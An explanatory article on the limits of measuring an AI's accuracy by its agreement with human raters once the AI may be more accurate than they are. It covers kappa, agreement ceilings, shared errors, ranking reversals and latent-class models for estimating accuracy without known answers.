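# Agreement with human raters as a test of AI systems that judge better than the raters

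## Human agreement as a test of an AI's judgement

Many AI systems make judgements that a person could also make, such as whether a tweet is positive, whether a claim is true or which of two summaries is better. Researchers usually test such a system by giving the same items to people, known as raters or annotators, and counting how often the AI gives the same verdict. They treat frequent agreement as a sign of good judgement, which is reasonable while the raters are the better judges. This becomes doubtful once the AI is correct more often than the raters, because the rater may then be the one who is wrong when they disagree, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

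When a human rater and an AI disagree, their answers alone do not show which is wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) used a task with a correct answer that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Raters had to name the most frequent colour in a picture of coloured shapes. One picture had 40 shapes, of which 15 were blue, 14 red and 11 yellow. If a rater answered red and an AI answered blue, a slow count would show that the rater was wrong. Ten raters hired through an online marketplace labelled 100 such pictures, and on average they were right 83.6% of the time about the colour and 54.2% of the time when asked to name the most frequent of five shapes. Most tasks that people give to AI judges cannot be checked by counting, so human verdicts have to stand in for the correct answer.

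### How the check works

In this test, several raters label each item, and researchers combine their labels into one reference label by majority vote or averaging. The AI labels the same items, and its score is the share of items on which it matches the reference label. Researchers then compare this score with human-human agreement, the rate at which two raters give the same verdict. They often describe an AI that reaches this rate as performing as well as a person.

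In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, for example, a widely used test of language understanding, five raters read a pair of sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote becomes the reference label. The best system that Xu and colleagues list matched that label on 91.9% of the test pairs, while their figures imply that two individual raters agreed on only about 77%. Papers often set such figures side by side, though they are not quite comparable, because a majority vote of five is steadier than one person's answer.

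Raw agreement rates also make judges who favour one answer look better than they are. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes on medical statistics, discusses a panel that reviewed whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If two members each answered "appropriate" at random 80% of the time, both would say "appropriate" on 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and "inappropriate" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance.

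Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement rate and Pₑ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If the two panel members agreed on 82.5% of cases and chance would give 68%, kappa is 0.145 / 0.32, or about 0.45. If each had said "appropriate" only half the time, chance would give 50%, and the same 82.5% would give a kappa of 0.65.

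Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared error, so two raters who follow the same mistaken rule will have a kappa of 1. James describes this as the difference between reliability, which means that raters apply a scheme consistently, and validity, which means that the scheme captures what it should. James adds that biased or oversimplified instructions can themselves produce high agreement.

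### Agreement, accuracy and the ceiling

Accuracy is the share of items on which a judge gives the correct answer. Agreement is the share on which two judges give the same answer. Researchers can always observe agreement but often not accuracy, so they use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy.

Many researchers have also mistaken human-human agreement for the highest score that an AI could reach. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that agreement between raters approximates an upper bound for a program that sorts tweets by sentiment. But reaching that level can mean little. On Albanian and Spanish tweets, two of the 13 languages studied, the program did barely better than random guessing, yet came very close to human-human agreement because the raters hardly agreed with one another.

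The true limit, the agreement ceiling, is the rate at which a judge who was always right would match the raters. Such a judge would match a rater on exactly the items the rater got right, so the ceiling equals the rater's accuracy. It is usually higher than human-human agreement, because two raters can disagree when either one makes a mistake. In the colour task, the ceiling against an average rater was 83.6%, while the published figures imply that two raters agreed on roughly 71 to 75% of the pictures. An AI that matched the raters on 80% would have exceeded human-human agreement and still been able to improve.

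Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same thing by simulation. They created two artificial raters who labelled each item yes or no with a probability that depended on a single number, so the raters favoured the right answer but often gave the wrong one. They then fitted a simple statistical model to 1,000 of these labels, half from each rater, and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model agreed with the raters at an average kappa of 0.35, while the raters agreed with each other at 0.16, because the model always gave the likelier answer and the raters sometimes didn't. Giving the raters different thresholds for a yes widened the model's lead, because its threshold fell between theirs and so was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The lead shrank, and in some settings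 vanished, when the raters used information that the model lacked. This probably explains why the belief in the lower limit lasted so long, since older language systems couldn't use much of the information their raters had.

### Why an AI and a rater disagree

A mismatch lowers the AI's score whatever its cause. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate several causes with a fact-checking task, in which raters mark each claim as true, false or unverifiable. The same task can illustrate the full list:

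- The AI is wrong. It marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as false, and the raters correctly mark it as true.
- A rater slipped. The rater knows the answer about Venus and marks the claim as true on one occasion, but marks it as false on another because of tiredness or distraction.
- The raters share a false belief. Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, but a rater without medical knowledge may mark that claim as false every time. If the whole panel lacks the knowledge, the majority vote will be wrong too.
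- Several answers are acceptable. "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is false on one reading, but a careful rater could defend "unverifiable", since the claim does not identify the study.
- The AI and the rater apply different standards. One marks a claim as true if most of the evidence supports it, and the other only if the evidence is conclusive. Each is right by its own rule.

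Chew and colleagues also express part of this as an equation. The label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y(i,j,t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

where μ is the correct answer, β is error that comes from the item itself, ρ is the rater's lasting tendency and σ is passing noise. Adding more raters reduces σ, because slips tend to cancel out. It reduces ρ only so far as the raters lean in different directions. Whatever error they all have in common stays in the reference label, however many of them there are. A majority vote therefore protects well against slips and hardly at all against a shared false belief.

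The equation allows only one correct answer per item, so μ itself is a problem when several answers are acceptable or standards differ. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticises standard practice for making the same assumption. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues offer a second version of their model that lets the true label differ from rater to rater.

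### How an AI can outdo the people it learned from

Psychologists had evidence that a system trained on people's labels could be more accurate than those people. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a later paper on teaching software to find noun phrases, still treated the raters' own scores as effectively an upper bound on any system trained on their labels.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and in every one the formula did at least as well (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting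 success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. Of the 136 studies in a later tally, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician, although in most of those 8 the clinicians had more information than the formula.

These results show that an expert can judge less accurately than a formula. They don't show that a formula can surpass the expert it imitates, because many of the formulas were based on the recorded outcomes of earlier cases. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, each of whom had rated 861 patients from neurotic to psychotic on the basis of a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear equation that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he compared the ratings and predictions with those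 diagnoses, 86% of the equations were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical equation's predictions at 0.31. When he fitted the equations on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than the psychologists.

The gain is small because the equation removes the psychologists' insight along with their inconsistency. It weighs the same scores the same way every time, while a psychologist gets tired or distracted and rates the same profile differently on different days. In Goldberg's figures, departures from their own linear rule lowered the psychologists' correlation by about 0.07 on average. Those departures also contained some real insight into patterns that a linear equation misses, which raised the correlation by about 0.05.

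By the same account, imitation should stop helping once the judges' inconsistency is gone. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists already removes most of it, and an equation fitted to that average did no better than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). Imitation also did not correct bad weights. A linear equation fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46, well above the typical equation fitted to a psychologist. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that misconceptions common to all the judges will carry over into the model.

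Dawes, a colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, suggested another explanation, that almost any linear equation may beat human judges if its weights have the right signs. If so, the equations' accuracy depended less on the particular psychologists they copied than Goldberg's account implies. The basic finding has held up whichever explanation is right. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies and found that models of judges were on the whole more accurate than the judges, and Kaufmann (2016) counted a gain in 42 of 52 tasks. There were clear exceptions, such as clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests and did considerably better than their models.

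Modern AI systems can gain in a similar way by learning from many people at once. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on records of chess games and found that some played better than the players in those records. The models had to choose the move they rated most probable, or close to it, instead of sampling freely. If six players in ten find the good move and the other four make four different blunders, such a model plays the good move every time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing errors and report no evidence of new reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the gain depends on the experts' errors being uncorrelated. If most of the players make the same blunder, the model will learn it.

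### Two assumptions behind the check

Agreement with raters is a good guide to an AI's accuracy under two assumptions. The first is that the raters are right more often than the AI. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, more often the less accurate one. If the AI is less accurate than the raters, most disagreements are its mistakes, and a higher agreement score usually means a better AI. Sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, meet this assumption by having experts more capable than the model score the result.

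The other assumption is that the raters' mistakes do not coincide with the AI's. Errors are independent if they coincide no more often than chance would produce, and shared if they coincide more often. Whenever both give the same wrong answer, the match counts in the AI's favour. Xu and colleagues prove that the match rate cannot overstate the AI's accuracy if, on the items the raters get wrong, the AI is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. They could test this condition on their pictures. In the colour task, both of the vision models they trained were right every time the raters were wrong. In the shape task, the weaker model was right on 57.9% of the pictures the raters got wrong, and the stronger one on 89.5%.

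Those models had learned from computer-generated pictures, not from the raters' answers, so there was little reason to expect them to repeat the raters' miscounts. Goldberg's equations, by contrast, were fitted to the psychologists' own judgements. Scoring them by their agreement with the psychologists would have rewarded them for copying the psychologists' mistaken weights.

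## How agreement changes once the AI is more accurate than its raters

An AI's agreement score shows no visible break at the crossover point, where the AI and its raters are equally accurate. If the AI's errors are independent of the raters' errors, the score keeps rising past that point and levels off at the raters' own accuracy. If the AI makes the same errors as the raters, the score can fall as the AI gets better. Both results follow from short calculations, which are simplest for questions with two possible answers.

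### Independent errors

Suppose an AI answers true-or-false questions correctly with probability p, a rater does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. Both are right on a share pq of the items. Both are wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − q), and they agree there too, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Their agreement rate is therefore

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For raters who are right 85% of the time, the formula gives these figures:

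| AI's accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.00% | 3.00% | 71.0% |
| 85% | 72.25% | 2.25% | 74.5% |
| 95% | 80.75% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 84.15% | 0.15% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 85.00% | 0.00% | 85.0% |

An AI that is right 85% of the time is in effect another rater, so two human raters also agree with each other 74.5% of the time. An AI that reaches this level of agreement is as accurate as the raters, and its agreement with them can rise another 10.5 points as it improves.

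Rearranging the formula gives A = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p. Each extra point of AI accuracy therefore adds 2q − 1 points of agreement, or 0.7 points when the raters are 85% accurate. This rate is the same on both sides of the crossover point. If the raters are only 60% accurate, the rate is 0.2, and an AI that improved from 60% to 100% accuracy would gain just eight points of agreement, from 52% to 60%.

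Researchers also use this kind of formula to convert a score against one set of labels into a score against another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on automatic marking of language models' answers, used AI-generated labels that matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. Its correction moves the estimated accuracy against human labels toward the level of random guessing. By the two-answer formula, a model that scored 90% against the AI-generated labels would score 88% against human ones. The correction assumes that the model is equally likely to match an AI-generated label whether that label is right or wrong.

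### Panels, lenient raters and more than two answers

Combining several raters into one reference label raises the level of agreement an accurate AI can reach. If five raters are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. An AI that is only as accurate as one of them would agree with that vote on 83% of items, while two individual raters would agree with each other on only 74.5%. Comparing those two figures would make the AI look better than a single rater, although they are equally accurate.

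In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rate the quality of scientific figures, the paper's AI agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, whereas pairs of raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper distinguishes these two measures and warns against taking agreement with the average as evidence of superhuman caption checking. A fair comparison would score each rater against the average of the others, and the AI against that same average.

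When a question has more than two possible answers, an AI and a rater who are both wrong may still disagree. If each wrong answer is equally likely, they coincide on one in K − 1 of the items that both get wrong, where K is the number of possible answers:

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(K − 1)

*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, applied this formula to a task with three possible answers. Its model agreed with the raters on 60.3% of items. The paper estimated the raters' accuracy at about 83.9%, based on how often they agreed with one another, and the model's at about 68.9%. Even a perfectly accurate model would therefore have agreed with the raters on only about 83.9% of items, so rater error accounted for part of the model's apparent 40-point shortfall.

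Raters may also make one kind of mistake more often than another. Many are lenient, and accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a version of the formula for raters who mark an AI's answers as correct or incorrect. If they accept a share s of the correct answers and a share α of the wrong ones, an AI with accuracy θ receives the score

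r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Suppose raters accept 95% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. They will accept 81% of the answers from an AI that is 80% accurate, 91.5% from one that is 95% accurate, and 95% from a perfect one. Their acceptance rate therefore overstates the accuracy of any AI below about 83% and understates it above that level. It still ranks the AIs correctly if the raters are equally lenient with all of them.

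### What noisy raters cost in sample size

Rater error shrinks the differences between AIs' scores, so researchers need more items to detect them. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that if two AIs differ in accuracy by ε, raters are right with probability q, and all errors are independent, the expected difference in the AIs' scores is (2q − 1)ε. For AIs that are 95% and 90% accurate, the expected difference falls from five points with perfect raters to 3.5 points with raters who are right 85% of the time, and to one point with raters who are right 60% of the time.

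Only items on which the two AIs give different answers can show which is more accurate. In this example, such items make up 14% of the total if the AIs' errors are independent, regardless of the raters' accuracy. Less accurate raters therefore shrink the expected difference between the AIs' agreement rates but leave its random variation almost unchanged. The number of items needed grows roughly as 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the raters' accuracy. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, a common minimum, researchers would need about 220 items with correct labels, about 450 with raters who are 85% accurate, and about 5,600 with raters who are 60% accurate.

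Using three raters per item reduces the number of items needed but increases the number of labels. If each rater is right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time, which cuts the 450 items to about 290. But those 290 items take about 860 labels, nearly twice as many as 450 items with one rater each. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the better of two AIs is to collect a single label on each of many items. A numerical search over more than four billion settings suggests that this also holds for small budgets. The result applies to ranking, where unlabelled items are cheap. A researcher who wants the agreement score to be close to the AI's accuracy still gains from a panel, because it raises the ceiling on that score.

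When measuring a single AI's accuracy, it takes more rater labels to match the value of one correct label once the AI is more accurate than the raters. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many imperfect labels are worth one correct label, assuming independent errors and a known rate of mislabelling. They found the number surprisingly low for realistic rates. It is low when the AI is less accurate than the raters. For an AI at 80% and raters at 95%, the variance of the estimate implies about 1.4 rater labels for each correct one. With raters at 85%, the figure is about 2.6 for an AI at 80%, 6.5 for an AI at 95% and 27 for an AI at 99%. Correct labels would measure a very accurate AI precisely because it makes few errors. Rater labels add the same amount of noise however accurate the AI is, and nearly all the disagreement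 they record with a very accurate AI comes from the raters' errors.

### Graded scores

Many judgements are scores on a scale, such as essay quality from 1 to 10. For these scores, researchers measure agreement by correlation, and the ceiling on the correlation follows from a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

Suppose each rater's score is the correct score plus an error, and the errors are independent of the correct score and of one another, with the same variance for every rater. The correlation between two raters, known as their reliability (ρ), is then the share of the variance in a rater's scores that comes from the correct score. A judge that always gave the correct score would correlate with each rater at the square root of ρ. For example, if two raters correlate at 0.49, this judge would correlate with either of them at 0.70.

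An imperfect AI's correlation with a rater is its correlation with the correct score multiplied by √ρ. Each rater's correlation with the correct score is √ρ, so the AI is more accurate than a rater once its own correlation with the correct score exceeds √ρ. If ρ is 0.49, an AI with a correlation of 0.70 with the correct score is as accurate as a rater, and its correlation with a rater is 0.49. An AI with a correlation of 0.90 with the correct score has a correlation of 0.63 with a rater, which looks mediocre to anyone who expects a good judge to come close to 1.

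The ceiling on agreement can be very low when raters' impressions vary. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), raters scored how safe a street looked in a photograph, and two raters of the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The estimated reliability of a single rating was 0.138, so a perfect predictor would correlate with one rater at only about 0.37. Averaging several ratings raised the ceiling to about 0.74. The paper's predictor reached 0.262, about 35% of that, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its low score.

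Researchers can divide an observed correlation by √ρ to estimate the AI's correlation with the correct score. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this correction does not make the scores more accurate or replace precise measurement, though it can help show whether a low correlation comes from measurement error. The result can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. This may be chance in a small sample, but in a large one it suggests that the AI and the rater share errors, which the correction assumes they do not.

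### Who is wrong when they disagree

On two-answer questions, the AI is wrong and the rater right on a share (1 − p)q of all items, and the reverse is true on a share p(1 − q). Given a disagreement, the probability that the AI is the one in error is therefore

(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

When raters are right 85% of the time, the AI is wrong in 59% of mismatches if its own accuracy is 80%, 50% if it is 85%, 23% if it is 95% and 5% if it is 99%. Someone who treats every mismatch as the AI's mistake would usually be right when the AI is 80% accurate, but wrong 19 times out of 20 when it is 99% accurate.

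Several raters can outweigh a more accurate AI if their errors are independent. When one rater contradicts an AI that is 95% accurate, the AI has a 23% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 63% if two raters contradict it and to 91% if three do. But if the three raters always make the same errors, they count as one rater, and the chance stays at 23%.

The formula matches an answer philosophers have given to the question of how much to trust one's own judgement after someone else disagrees. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga argues that people should set aside their reasoning about the disputed point and ask what chance they would have given themselves of being right if they had known only that such a disagreement would arise. For two equally good judges, the answer is 50%. Elga extends this view to judges who are better or worse than oneself. It implies that a rater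 who is right 85% of the time and disagrees with an AI that is right 95% of the time should be 23% confident in their own answer, even if that answer seems obvious.

Following this advice requires a value for p, which the check was supposed to find. Someone who believes the AI is 80% accurate will attribute most disagreements to the AI's errors, while someone who believes it is 95% accurate will attribute most of them to the raters' errors. The agreement rate alone can't show whether the AI or the raters are more accurate, because swapping p and q doesn't change A. The agreement rate is 81.5% if the AI is 95% accurate and the raters are 85% accurate, or the reverse.

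Elga describes two people who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one assumed in each dispute that the other was probably wrong, that person would become confident of being the better judge without any evidence of it. Raters make the same mistake if they count every mismatch against an AI and then conclude from the count that they are the better judges. Some methods, such as one by Lehner of the research organisation MITRE, start instead from how often the raters agree with one another.

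### Errors that coincide

Errors are rarely completely independent, because some items are harder than others for everyone. In Xu and colleagues' colour task, a rater's accuracy was 85.0% on the pictures that another rater had got right, against 83.6% overall. In their shape task, it was 58.6% against 54.2%. These dependences are small, but an AI's errors may be less independent of its raters' errors.

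Without independence, the agreement rate and the raters' accuracy no longer fix the AI's accuracy, but they do limit it. Let e be the share of items that the raters get wrong, D the share on which the AI disagrees with them, and a the share that the AI gets wrong. Then

|D − e| ≤ a ≤ D + e

If two of the AI's verdict, the rater's verdict and the correct answer differ on an item, the third must differ from at least one of them. Each of the shares a, e and D is therefore no larger than the sum of the other two, so a ≤ D + e, a ≥ D − e and a ≥ e − D.

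This holds for any number of possible answers and any pattern of errors, but the range is wide. Suppose that raters who are wrong on 15% of items disagree with an AI on 18.5%. If the errors are independent, the AI is wrong on 5%. Without that assumption, it could be wrong on anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, so it might be much better than the raters or much worse.

The lower limit is useful when the AI disagrees with the raters on more items than they get wrong, because some of the disagreements must then be the AI's own errors. If the raters are wrong on 15% of items, an AI that disagrees with them on 25% must be wrong on at least 10%.

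If the AI disagrees with the raters on fewer items than they get wrong, it must be repeating some of their errors. For example, if raters are 85% accurate and the AI agrees with them 95% of the time, it gives their wrong answer on at least 10% of the items. If its errors were independent of theirs, agreement would be at or below 85%. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and notes that a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scored 86.1%, too low for this limit to matter yet. The limit is also uncertain, because the estimate comes from 197 clips that one person checked.

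Spam filters became more accurate than human raters long before language models did. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that the best filters misclassified less than 0.5% of a carefully labelled set of emails, while people who sorted emails by hand misclassified 3 to 7%. They calculate that if researchers used labels with a 6% error rate to test a filter with a true error rate of 0.5%, its measured error rate would be between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of its errors matched errors in the labels. A filter with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured rate between 5.0% and 7.0%, so it could score better than the more accurate filter.

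### How an improvement can lower agreement

Suppose raters get 15 of 100 true-or-false items wrong, and an AI gets 10 of those 15 wrong and everything else right. The AI is 90% accurate. It disagrees with the raters only on the other five items they got wrong, so its agreement rate is 95%. If its developers then correct all 10 errors, the AI becomes 100% accurate but disagrees with the raters on all 15 of their mistakes, so its agreement rate falls to 85%.

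An improvement can raise or lower the score, depending on which errors it removes. On a two-answer question, correcting an error that the raters don't share turns a disagreement into an agreement, and correcting a shared error does the reverse. The score therefore rises only if fewer than half of the corrected errors were shared. When errors are independent and the raters are 85% accurate, they share 15% of the AI's errors. Out of every 100 corrections, 85 then raise the score and 15 lower it, for a net gain of 70 agreements, which is the factor of 0.7 in the first formula.

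The score can also rise and then fall as the AI improves. If the AI had begun with 10 further errors on items that the raters got right, it would have been 80% accurate and agreed with them on 85% of items. Correcting those 10 errors first would raise its score to 95%, and then correcting the 10 shared ones would lower it to 85%, so the AI would get the same score at 100% accuracy as at 80%.

This effect can reverse a whole ranking of AIs. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge who scores several AIs on two-answer questions, where each AI is right whenever the judge is right and also on some items that the judge gets wrong. The judge shares every error an AI makes, so the AI's agreement with the judge equals the judge's accuracy plus the AI's error rate. The most accurate AI therefore gets the lowest agreement score.

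They illustrated this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using the language model GPT-4 as the judge, which got 84% of the questions right. They used its answers to score Claude Sonnet and hypothetical, more accurate versions of Claude, which they created by correcting some of its wrong answers. GPT-4's labels badly distorted the ranking. In a more realistic test, Llama-3 70B, which got 79% of the questions right, scored ten leading models. Its labels changed their order a great deal, though they did not fully reverse it.

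These judges were AIs, and other AIs may share an AI's errors more often than a person's. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that a better classifier is mostly right wherever a worse one is, which is close to the condition for a full reversal, but that evidence concerns pairs of machine classifiers. The vision models in the colour task shared none of the raters' errors, so their agreement with those raters would have risen with accuracy.

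Agreement with raters can rank the worse of two AIs first even if the raters are right more often than not on every kind of item. For example, suppose that only the better AI is right on 8% of items and only the worse one is right on 3%, so the better AI is five points more accurate. The raters are right on 60% of the first group, which are hard for people, and on 95% of the second. In agreement with the raters, the better AI gains a net 1.6 points on the first group (8 × (60% − 40%)) and loses 2.7 on the second (3 × (95% − 5%)), so it finishes 1.1 points behind. Dorner and Hardt give the general condition for this, which depends on whether the raters' errors favour the worse AI.

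Even highly accurate raters can rank two AIs in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that, for two-answer questions and with no further assumptions, a judge with accuracy q is guaranteed to rank two AIs correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − q). For raters who are 85% accurate, the difference must be more than 30 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so raters would have to be more than 99% accurate to guarantee the correct ranking.

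Researchers can correct the scores if they also have correct labels for some of the items. They measure how far the raters' labels misstate the AI's accuracy on those items and subtract that amount from its score on the rest. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge, human or AI, is no more accurate than the AI being tested, even an unlimited supply of the judge's labels cannot reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

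## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Researchers cannot tell how accurate an AI or a rater is from the agreement rate between the two alone. With a third judge, they can calculate each judge's accuracy from the three pairwise agreement rates, without knowing any correct answers. This calculation assumes that the judges make errors independently. If the judges share errors, the more accurate of two judges can look like the less accurate one.

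### Solving for three accuracies

For true-or-false questions, it helps to replace each judge's accuracy with d = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. If a₁₂ is the agreement rate of judges 1 and 2, the two-judge formula becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂

An agreement rate of 81.5% gives a product of 0.63. This is consistent with one judge being 95% accurate and the other 85%, in either order, or with both judges being about 90% accurate.

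A third judge adds two more products, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃. Multiplying the two products that contain d₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves d₁ squared, so

d₁ = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose an AI agrees with one human rater on 81.5% of items and with another on 77%, while the two humans agree with each other on 71%. The three products are 0.63, 0.54 and 0.42. The AI's d is √(0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42) = 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 85% for the first human and 80% for the second. The equations also have a mirror-image solution with accuracies of 5%, 15% and 20%, so the researcher has to assume that the judges do better than guessing.

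Dividing d₁ by d₂ gives (2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1). The method therefore ranks the AI above the first human if the AI agrees with the second human more often than the first human does. This ranking can be wrong, because two people may agree for reasons other than being right.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

In the example, independent errors would make both humans wrong on 3% of the items. If they are instead both wrong on 7.5%, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken rule, they agree with each other on 80% of items. Their accuracies are still 85% and 80%, the AI is still 95% accurate, and the AI's agreement with each of them has not changed. But the formula now gives estimated accuracies of 88% for the AI, 92% for the first human and 86% for the second. The first human's estimate is higher than the AI's whenever the humans agree on more than 77% of items, which happens when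 they are both wrong on more than 6%.

The estimates are also misleading about single items. When both humans contradict the AI in this example, the AI is right 66% of the time, but the estimated accuracies imply that it is right only 9% of the time. Someone who used them to settle these disputes would always side with the humans and be wrong in two cases out of three. Knowing the true accuracies would not fix this, because combining them with the assumption of independence still gives the AI only a 46% chance of being right. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a more extreme case with three judges, in which using the correct error rate for each judge still leads to the wrong answer with near-certainty.

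Three agreement rates usually give a plausible result whether or not the judges' errors are independent. The only warning sign is an occasional estimate above 100%. With a fourth judge, researchers can test the assumption. If the errors are independent, d₁d₂ × d₃d₄ should equal d₁d₃ × d₂d₄, and researchers can calculate both products from the agreement rates. A mismatch can reveal a pair of judges who share errors that the others don't.

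This method cannot expose an error that all the humans share. Suppose every human rater holds the same false belief about 10% of the items, and each follows the common belief, right or wrong, 95% of the time. Each human is then right on 86% of items. An AI that is always right agrees with each of them on 86%, while the humans agree with one another on 90.5%. From these rates, the formula estimates accuracy at 95% for the humans and 90% for the AI, and the check with a fourth judge reveals no problem. The formula has in fact estimated how often each judge follows the common belief. Adding more raters who hold that belief would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

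### Latent-class models

The formula above also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on true and false claims, but lenient raters are more accurate on true ones. If half the claims are true, raters who accept 95% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones are 85% accurate overall. Any two of them agree on 76.5% of items, compared with 74.5% if they were 85% accurate on both kinds of claim, so the formula overestimates their accuracy at 86.4%.

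Latent-class models deal with this by estimating separate error rates for each correct answer, which is treated as a hidden, or latent, category. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard version in 1979. They had in mind patient records, where several clinicians may answer the same question about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their procedure starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates against those answers, uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize. Raters who often contradict the emerging consensus gradually have less influence on the result.

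This too needs a third judge, because two judges supply fewer observable quantities than there are unknowns. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that two judges supply three observable quantities: how often each says "true" and how far their verdicts vary together. There are five unknowns: the share of claims that are true and two error rates for each judge. Three judges supply seven observable quantities for seven unknowns.

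Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can be enough if there are two batches of items with different shares of true claims. Each batch supplies three quantities, so there are six to solve for the six unknowns, which are the two shares and four error rates. Their paper was about diagnostic tests, where a disease can easily be more common in one group of patients than in another. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that each judge's error rates are the same in both batches. AI judges may not meet the second condition. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that assessed whether software agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18 to 48% among the longest third.

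Several papers from 2026 extend the 1979 model. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) keeps its error rates but does not force each item into a single category. If the model gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, the AI that produced it receives 0.7 of a point. The aim is a ranking of AIs that changes little when some raters drop out. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, 65 raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers. There the method gave the most stable ranking of six chatbots, and majority vote the least stable. On two data sets with more agreement, all the methods were perfectly stable, and on a small medical data set majority vote was slightly more stable. In simulations, where the correct answers were known, the 1979 model recovered them most accurately.

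A ranking can be stable without being accurate, because raters who all make the same mistake will produce the same wrong ranking whichever of them drop out. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model, like its predecessor, assumes that raters' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Sorting items into categories, as the model does, can also limit accuracy. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when the quality being judged is continuous, part of the 1979 model's error remains however many items it is given.

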